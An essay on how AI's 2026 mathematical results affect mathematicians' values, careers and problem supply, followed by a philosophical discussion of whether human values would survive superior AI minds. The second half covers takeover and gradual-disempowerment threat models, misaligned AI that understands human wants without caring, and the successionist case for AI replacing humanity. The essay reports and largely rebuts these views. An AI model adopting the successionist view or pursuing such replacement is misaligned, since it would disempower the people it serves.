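Before most of these results, mathematicians had tried to write down what they care about. On June 2, Jim Portegies and fifteen colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration says that proofs should give certainty and also show why a conclusion is true, that results should have authors who take credit and responsibility for them, and that anyone should be able to check an argument without secret knowledge or equipment.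 It also says that mathematicians should share standards of depth and difficulty and choose their own research questions. More than 2,100 mathematicians had signed it by June 11, according to Harris's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026).

In June, one of the declaration's main concerns was that AI produces convincing arguments that may be wrong, and it advised governments not to believe the hype. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal raised a different concern in their own statement on September 11. They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields, but the statement, which Tao posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. The medallists say a new result normally leads to years of talks and simplifications, until a student can learn it from a textbook.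 If companies produce results faster than people can do this work, they argue, the ideas may never become part of mathematics.

Understanding was a goal of mathematics before September, though emphasizing it now could look like another retreat to whatever machines can't do yet, which Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao had themselves warned against when they proposed their Copernican view. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, defended understanding as a goal in a well-known 1994 essay. In a July panel discussion transcribed in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026*, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said that understanding is what mathematicians have always valued.

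Understanding is an old goal in mathematics, but mathematicians' prizes suggest that for a long time they mostly rewarded solving hard problems. This was easier to recognize than understanding, and people could do it only by understanding a subject. An audience member at the same event complained that mathematicians have never respected teaching and exposition as much. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy had called exposition work for second-rate minds. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, thought that AI might finally lead mathematicians to give human understanding the recognition it deserves.

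Some mathematicians think the medallists were wrong. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that understanding is what matters, but says that ideas of understanding have changed before. The classification of the finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks it need not be a defect if an AI's proof takes a whole community of mathematicians to interpret.

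There is already some evidence for his view. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the panel that, a week after the AI disproved Erdős's conjecture, people had understood its proof well enough to use the ideas in it to solve a separate problem, about sums and products of numbers. Gamburd fears that later proofs will be too long or strange for anyone to follow in a lifetime. A proof checker accepts a correct proof whether or not people can read it, so training a model only on the checker's results doesn't reward clarity. Companies could also train models to explain their proofs, but they would have to choose to do so.

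### Klainerman on what mathematics is for

Klainerman also says that people who expect machines to replace mathematicians misunderstand the purpose of mathematics. He thinks a proof confirms a discovery, much as an experiment does in physics, and that the discovery itself is usually a concept. He supports this with his contrast between Abel's proof, which mathematicians have largely forgotten, and Galois's theory, which they still use everywhere.

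He gives an even clearer example from geometry. When René Descartes described points by pairs of numbers, people could turn old problems about lines and circles into algebra. At first this gave them new proofs of known theorems, so someone who counted only new theorems would have thought it a minor achievement. Later it helped make calculus possible.

Klainerman applies the same standard to his own work. He and his colleagues have a complete proof about the stability of black holes, but it is well over two thousand pages long, and he knows of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows what is going on. He is equally critical of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. He thinks it teaches people little about real fluids because the flows it describes are so unnatural.

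Cohn (2026) adds in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that even people who only want answers need understanding. Someone who doesn't understand a subject often can't tell which question to ask. For example, an engineer might ask an AI whether a bridge will withstand a certain wind when the real danger is people walking across it in step.

Klainerman and Cohn give good reasons to want more from mathematics than a list of true statements, but they don't show that people will remain the ones who provide it. Klainerman says that even if machines proved every theorem, mathematicians would still decide which questions matter and develop the concepts that make the answers illuminating. But machines might learn to do that too. Gamburd describes a way to test this, proposed by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. Researchers would give a program no human mathematics and ask it to settle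 a conjecture whose known proof relies on elaborate theories. Sarnak expects it to fail. If it succeeded, he says, people would know that important statements were true without understanding why.

### Using up the good problems

In a post on September 8, Tao (2026) warned that AI companies were mining good open problems in a way that could make them scarce. He compared this to a country running out of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most problems are too easy, too hard, or lead nowhere. A good one is just difficult enough that people learn something new by trying to solve it.

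Young mathematicians need such problems most. Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions* describes one of Tao's examples, in which a young mathematician named Stadlmann published a result about the gaps between prime numbers. Within days, several AI companies announced stronger versions. Tao was relieved that she had published first. If the companies had been a week earlier, she might have had nothing to show for her work, although she would have understood the subject just as well.

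Tao also fears that mathematicians will stop talking to one another. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians might then keep promising ideas secret, as some did in the sixteenth century, when Niccolò Tartaglia made Gerolamo Cardano swear an oath of secrecy before telling him how to solve cubic equations.

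It is too early to say whether good problems are running out. Solving one often raises others, as Erdős's conjecture did, and Klainerman expects AI to push mathematicians back toward physics and other sciences for new questions. But good problems could still run out if they are solved faster than new ones appear. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that by October 9 Tao was saying that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone was actively harmful to mathematics. Later that month he told the reporter Elisabeth Bumiller that he was on a "war footing". Her article, *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, says he was doing very little mathematics himself.

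### People who wanted to be first, and people who didn't

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, says in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* that truth and beauty are there when a mathematician steps back, but that "when you're zoomed in, you just want to win". At twelve he got most of the problems wrong in a national competition, then spent hours at a university blackboard until he had solved one of them. Later he gave up enjoyable side projects for several years to improve his chances of winning the medal.

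Tsimerman expects AI to be better than people at mathematics within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears he would be training them for careers that may not exist, and he has moved much of his own research to AI safety. He has also said that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem-solving and may not want to continue without it. Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible, partly because they demoralize the young. Their effect on the young is a reason to make them carefully, but it doesn't show they are false.

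OpenAI's October papers answered 16 questions that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, had been working on for years. Jagran Josh's *'Annihilated My Research Area'* quotes him as saying that he cried that night and woke his daughter, and that OpenAI had annihilated his field. A reader objected online that nobody can annihilate a field by solving its problems, which is true in the sense that there is now more to know about the subject. But Duminil-Copin had lost the work he had planned to do with his students and colleagues, and no one had asked him whether he wanted the answers that way.

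*AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (Ranade, 2026) describes a student who came to Ranade's office the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement and said they needed therapy. Another student, who used to be very motivated, no longer felt like making any effort because the models could do everything. We can't tell from two students how common such feelings are or how long they will last.

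Many mathematicians are more cheerful. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, finds the discussion on mathematical blogs generally positive and encouraging. But most people who write for those blogs have secure jobs, and someone who has decided to leave mathematics has little reason to write for them.

Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, remembers fellow students who gave up research because they couldn't keep up with the quickest people in the class. He says every mathematician will now learn how that feels. When Venkatesh arrived at graduate school, he too met people who were much better at mathematics than he was, but he decided he was happy to spend his life on a beautiful subject without being the best at it. He expects people would still do mathematics even if AI could prove things and ask questions as interesting as theirs.

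Venkatesh is an unusual example, since he went on to win a Fields Medal and has a permanent position. But there have always been mathematicians who knew others were better. They loved the subject enough to stay, and had reason to think they could still add something to it. With AI, they might still love the subject but no longer have reason to think they can add to it.

### Why a theorem is not like a game of chess

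Two friends can still play chess however many games the machines have played, and the winner has still beaten her friend. But people can solve an open problem for the first time only once. Duminil-Copin could study OpenAI's answers to his 16 questions, or look for better ones, but he could no longer be the first to answer them. Mathematicians also can't keep AI away from a problem the way tournament organizers keep phones away from the board.

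Part of mathematics resembles chess. Kontorovich says he can push a button and get a model to score perfectly on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, but teenagers still enter it. Vakil explains that a student's answer is exciting because the student has learned to think, whether or not a machine could have answered too.

Kontorovich tells his students that a forklift is good for loading heavy pallets onto a lorry but useless for training at the gym. Homework is like training, because nobody needs the answers. Research is like both training and loading pallets, because the struggle improves the mathematician and other people may need the theorem. The redundancy argument therefore applies much more to research than to chess.

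Funding widens the difference between chess and mathematics. Sponsors pay chess players because people like watching them play each other. Universities and governments pay mathematicians partly because they expect new results and trained students. Vakil worries that officials will use AI as an excuse to cut graduate programmes, and says such cuts are already happening. If they continue, many people who would be content to do mathematics without being the best may not be able to afford it.

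De Toffoli and Duede are therefore right that mathematicians can't simply copy chess players. They also say that even if AI gave people proofs they could understand, mathematicians would still have concepts to develop, communities to sustain and new questions to ask. That is a good description of mathematics at the end of 2026. If machines became better at all of this too, mathematicians would be left with the pleasure of understanding something for themselves and sharing it with other people. That pleasure would be worth having, but it is much closer to "keep playing" than De Toffoli and Duede would like.

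Humans were also still in charge of chess and Go, an advantage that people might lose after an intelligence explosion. People wrote the rules, paid the prizes and decided whether to allow machines. In May 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, DeepMind retired it from competition, and the professionals went back to playing each other.

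## Whether human values would last in a world run by superior minds

Human values could withstand every argument against them and still disappear if superior minds were in charge. Even if Chopin's mazurkas were still beautiful in a universe of machines that preferred the sound of a dentist's drill, nobody there would play them.

### Yudkowsky's case that value is fragile

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. Those goals would also have to inherit what he calls metamorals, roughly the standards people use to improve their morals. He would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, but he thinks such a galaxy is very unlikely to come about by accident.

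Each of Yudkowsky's examples describes a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks one. Without boredom, it might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Without any wish for its feelings to be about something real, it might spend eternity feeling that it had just helped a friend, though it had no friends. If it didn't value experience, it might make genuine discoveries with no one there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible.

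Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not feel boredom, useful as boredom seems, because it can explore its options without getting bored. A woman who moves to a new town tries several restaurants to find out which is best. If she cared only about the quality of her dinner, she would then eat at the best one every night. Most people eventually go somewhere else because they want a change, and that wish comes from human evolution rather than from intelligence.

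Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The standard example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. However intelligent it became, it wouldn't give up that goal, because it would judge any change to its goals by how many paperclips would result. People sometimes reason in the same way. A mother wouldn't take a pill that made her stop loving her children, even if she knew she would be happier.

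The examples show that one missing value could ruin a future, but they don't show that any value will be missing. *On the fragility of values* replies that values are fragile mainly when someone is trying to define them. Suppose a machine adds a score for human values, which can run into the thousands, to a score for some pointless goal, which can't exceed one. It would never give up more than one point of human value for the pointless goal, so its world would still be very good. This is reassuring about a machine with an extra goal, but Yudkowsky's examples are about a missing value.

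Conveying human values to a machine looks less hopeless now than it did in 2009, because language models learn a great deal about them from human writing. According to *Varieties of doom*, AIs will probably understand what people mean by the goals they give them before becoming superintelligent. Making a machine care about what it understands is harder. It could know what people want and still not care, as a con man may know exactly what a lonely widow longs for without caring about her.

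### Whether wiser minds would agree about what is good

Some people expect superior minds to also be morally wiser. They can argue that if there are facts about what is good, a mind better than people at discovering facts should discover those too. People already seem to have made some moral discoveries. Arguments helped persuade them that slavery was wrong, and societies with little contact have separately come to prize honesty and generosity.

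The humans in all of those societies already cared about one another to some degree. A mind that started without any such concern might learn that cruelty is wrong and still not care. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without feeling some reluctance to do it. If they are right, an indifferent machine wouldn't be making moral judgements, but it could still predict everyone else's while it pursued its own goals.

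Superior minds might also come to share some human values because those values are useful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, considers this in his talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (2025). Minds that want to spread through space have to keep learning in order to build spaceships. Any mind that can represent itself may be conscious. Cooperation is often useful too, but Carlsmith points out that it may not help the weak. He also doubts that beauty is just good design, since missiles work well and aren't especially beautiful.

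Superior minds are therefore fairly likely to share human curiosity, at least as a means to other things. They are less likely to share people's kindness toward weaker creatures, which would then include humans. If they did turn out to be kind, human music might survive even if they could not appreciate it. They could let people go on playing mazurkas because people enjoy them, just as a tone-deaf father might pay for his daughter's piano lessons.

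### Culture that no longer depends on people

Human values could also fade without any machine setting out to replace them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has to keep them healthy and reasonably content, but it would have less reason to if its revenue came from AI companies instead.

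Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to organisms that need human hosts. A custom that helps its hosts, such as a good way of settling quarrels, tends to spread as they prosper. Harmful ideas can spread too, but an idea that ruins a community soon has nobody left there to pass it on. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. If machines could produce ideas and pass them on to one another, an idea could spread even as the people around it died out.

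The historian Yuval Noah Harari said at Davos in January that most of the words in our minds will soon come from a machine (*Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs*, The Christian Post, 2026). Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern that already spreads easily through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, and the posts became training data for later models. Nobody had decided to preserve Sydney, which did little harm, but a few lines of prompting could then produce something like it in models from other companies.

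Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a future in which human culture could flourish but would have little influence. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did but live in states that other people dominate. The comparison isn't very comforting, since many Indigenous languages no longer have young speakers. In absolute disempowerment, machines would make culture mainly for one another, and people couldn't understand it or benefit from it.

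People might notice this happening and still find it hard to stop. In his Harvard lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and invest money better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can spend the profits from replacing workers on changing laws and public opinion. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know people don't want to hand control to AIs, but have no better plan.

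Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, while people also organize and resist. People also act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a sound bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

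This is a fair objection to any claim that the decline is inevitable. Chess organizers keep phones away from the board, and the Fields medallists protested within days of the Navier–Stokes announcement. But a strike works because an employer needs the workers. People who want to resist will have much more power before machines can replace them than afterwards.

### Gardeners and Builders

Carlsmith accepts that human workers will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive, but he distinguishes labour from the values that direct it. Parents who hire a security guard out of love for their children are acting on that love, even though the guard does the work. Machines might similarly do all the work in the service of human values.

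Those values could still lose out to others. Sometimes competition leaves everyone worse off, as in an arms race that both countries would rather avoid, but the competitors can escape it if they can make an agreement they all trust. Carlsmith worries more about competitors he calls locusts, which only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a galaxy would let its owners reach the next one slightly sooner. Locusts would burn it, unlike people who wanted to live there or a machine that wanted to turn it into paperclips. Nobody could offer the locusts a better deal, because they would already be doing what they wanted.

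Much less greedy competitors could also crowd out human values. Suppose two groups, the Builders and the Gardeners, start with equal resources. The Builders grow by 10% a year. The Gardeners grow by 9%, because they spend more on gardens and concerts. Even if nobody attacks the Gardeners and they never lose interest in gardens, the ratio of the Builders' resources to theirs is multiplied by 1.10/1.09 each year, a rise of a little under 1%. After 100 years the ratio is about 2.5 to 1, so the Builders hold 71% of the total. After 500 years it is about 96 to 1, and they hold 99%.

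After a century the Gardeners have about 5,500 times as much as they started with, and secure property rights would let them keep their gardens however small their share became. But somebody has to enforce those rights, and the Builders could use part of their 71% share to change the law.

An agreement could stop the Gardeners' share from shrinking. If the Builders like gardens too, and neglect them only because they fear falling behind, both groups could promise to spend the same amount on beauty. If the Builders care only about growth, they have no reason to promise anything. The Gardeners could then copy them by saving now and planting gardens later. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this kind of copying *strategy-stealing*, and Carlsmith discusses the assumption that people with good values can always do it. One danger is that after three centuries of saving, the Gardeners' descendants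 might value it for its own sake.

Growth also has to slow down eventually. If the two groups started with equal shares of the roughly 20 trillion watts humanity uses now, and their energy use grew at these rates, they would need the Sun's entire output in about 330 years. The Builders would have about 95% of it. Even if the groups travelled at the speed of light, they could not reach new stars fast enough to keep growing by 9% a year. Once neither group could grow, the Gardeners' spending on gardens would no longer reduce their share, and they could keep their 5% for as long as they could defend it. A reader of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80%, but Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about this.

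The example also assumes that beauty always slows growth, and by the same amount for centuries. If pleasant towns attracted the best engineers, the Gardeners might grow faster than the Builders, and the same arithmetic would then favour them. This is more likely while the engineers are people, because machines might not mind where they worked.

### Cohen on replacing one good thing with another

G. A. Cohen's bias toward keeping valuable things that already exist is one reason to think that losing human values would matter even if something better replaced them. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, distinguishes valuing something as the particular thing it is from valuing it only for how much value it has. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks that person has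 treated the original as a mere container for beauty.

Nebel doubts that everything valuable gives people a reason to preserve it, since nobody has a reason to keep a sandcastle for ever. He also imagines that someone could recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, but only by destroying a medieval fake that was valuable in its own way. Nebel thinks there would be a reason to recover the book, but Cohen's principle supports only preserving the fake, because the original no longer exists.

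The same problem would arise if machines had already replaced human music with valuable music of their own, because Cohen's principle would then favour keeping the machines' music. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, similarly objects that a replacement gains the same extra value as soon as it exists. People might then have to dread the change beforehand and be content with it afterwards. The principle therefore supports keeping human music now, but it would not support descendants who wanted to bring it back after it had been replaced.

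It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would have any reason to share this bias. On Cohen's view it would, as long as human music has value of its own. Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, ties the reason to preserve something to valuing it, so on his view a machine that didn't value the music would have no reason to preserve it. Nebel prefers to apply the principle to beings for whom things can go well or badly, which gives the machine a reason to keep people, though not necessarily their music. Nebel's version would be the hardest for a superintelligence to dismiss, because a machine that couldn't appreciate a mazurka could still understand that things can go badly for the pianist.

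### Scheffler on the people who come after us

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) gives a different reason to care whether human life continues. He uses "afterlife" to mean the lives that other people will lead after we die. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent to this. Fewer would want children, and researchers might lose interest in curing cancer, though many of them already expect the cure to come only after they are dead.

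Scheffler also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. No one has to die early, but humanity is dying out. Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread in such a world, and that people might even get less out of books and good meals. He concludes that in some respects, the existence of strangers who are not yet born matters more to us than our own survival.

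Scheffler admits that these are guesses about how people would react. People in the novel might despair mainly because they had expected humanity to continue. Scheffler doubts this, and thinks people who grew up knowing they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He may be right about cancer research and cathedrals, but some activities would clearly still be worthwhile. Aspirin, Thomas Nagel's example, would still cure a headache, and the last children on Earth would still need someone to comfort them after nightmares.

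After an intelligence explosion, there might be no people but a great many other minds. Danaher argues that artificial offspring could continue the kind of afterlife Scheffler describes. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* notes that Scheffler considers caregiver robots but doesn't think they would be enough.

Whether machines would be adequate successors seems to depend on the project. A cancer researcher needs successors who can get cancer, but a composer needs listeners, and a machine that loved music as people do might be one. Scheffler says that people who belong to a tradition can think of their successors as sharing their values, so the future seems less like "a gathering of strangers". In that respect, machines that loved Chopin's music might be better successors for a pianist than human descendants who had forgotten it.

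### The case for being replaced

Some people want AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium in New York about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. When former congressman Brad Carson said that AI could be just a tool, the organizer, Dan Faggella, replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Google co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution.

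The British philosopher Nick Land took a more extreme view in the 1990s, writing that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". As Carlsmith explains, Land thinks capitalism already tends toward the pursuit of power for its own sake. Land also believes that intelligence has a drive to keep thinking, and that minds that follow this drive will defeat minds with a fixed goal, such as making paperclips or looking after people.

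Land may be right about who would win, but winning doesn't make the winners better. Japanese knotweed outcompetes most garden plants, but that doesn't mean it should replace them. If "better" means wiser or happier, successionists have to show that the winners would be so. The Builders were neither wiser nor happier than the Gardeners they defeated.

Even if the new minds were better, that would be a reason to create them, not to get rid of people, since both could exist. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so minds that used the rest could leave the planet to humans and give up almost nothing. Futurism also points out a tension between the successionists' treatment of humans as expendable and their belief that intelligent, conscious beings, which include humans, are enormously important.

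The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals but indulgent toward descendants, even very different ones. He counts AIs as our descendants because humans pass on culture as well as genes, and AIs are inheriting human culture. But he says the descendants most worth indulging are those who do the least harm to other descendants. Machines that pushed our grandchildren aside would not meet that standard.

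### Alexander's two stories

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, can imagine siding with either camp. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he tells an optimistic story in which robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, squabble over politics, and make art that people might not understand. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between, and would want to know whether the AIs were conscious, whether they were separate individuals, and whether they cared about art and philosophy.

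Alexander doubts that people will avoid the choice by merging with AI. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. Alexander replies with the example of chess. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. He thinks a merged mind would soon fall behind an AI in the same way.

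Even if the AIs had everything on his list, Alexander would still have a reservation about their replacing people by force. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth's resources. These aliens are more advanced than people and presumably conscious, but he thinks even Page would want to fight them. Bernard Williams used his aliens to ask about loyalty to humanity, but Alexander appeals to rights to life, liberty and property. He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace people by force.

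Ruling out force is important but may not be enough. In Alexander's optimistic story, humans might die out because they enjoy robots more than real relationships. He can regard this future as basically fine, but it isn't obvious that people would have chosen it. Individual choices can add up to a result nobody wanted, as when families leave a village one by one, each for a good reason, until the school has to close.

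### The danger of freezing today's values

People could try to prevent all this by controlling which minds may exist and how fast they may grow. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some such control, but it frightens him. He compares it to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. Rulers with enough power to stop every locust could also stop people from learning anything new or experimenting with how to live.

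*How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes that people should give moral weight to a future only if they find it recognizably human, because a civilization becomes harder to judge the more it differs from our own. But people in different centuries would recognize different futures as human. In the Middle Ages, rich English families set up foundations that paid priests to sing masses for their souls for ever. An Act of 1547 abolished these foundations, which would have horrified the donors. If the donors had owned a superintelligence that enforced their wishes, priests would still be singing those masses today, and serfdom might still exist to fund them.

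Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit people's metamorals, the standards they use to revise their morals, as well as the morals themselves, so that values can still change. Protecting the ways people learn would leave them free to change their minds, but this would be hard to do if machines could manipulate people without their noticing.

It would be easier to protect people from being crowded out. Many of those who turned against slavery could explain what had changed their minds, but in the example gardens became rare without anyone finding a fault in them. A law could guarantee the Gardeners enough land for their gardens, however rich the Builders became, and still let the Gardeners' grandchildren decide to grow something else.
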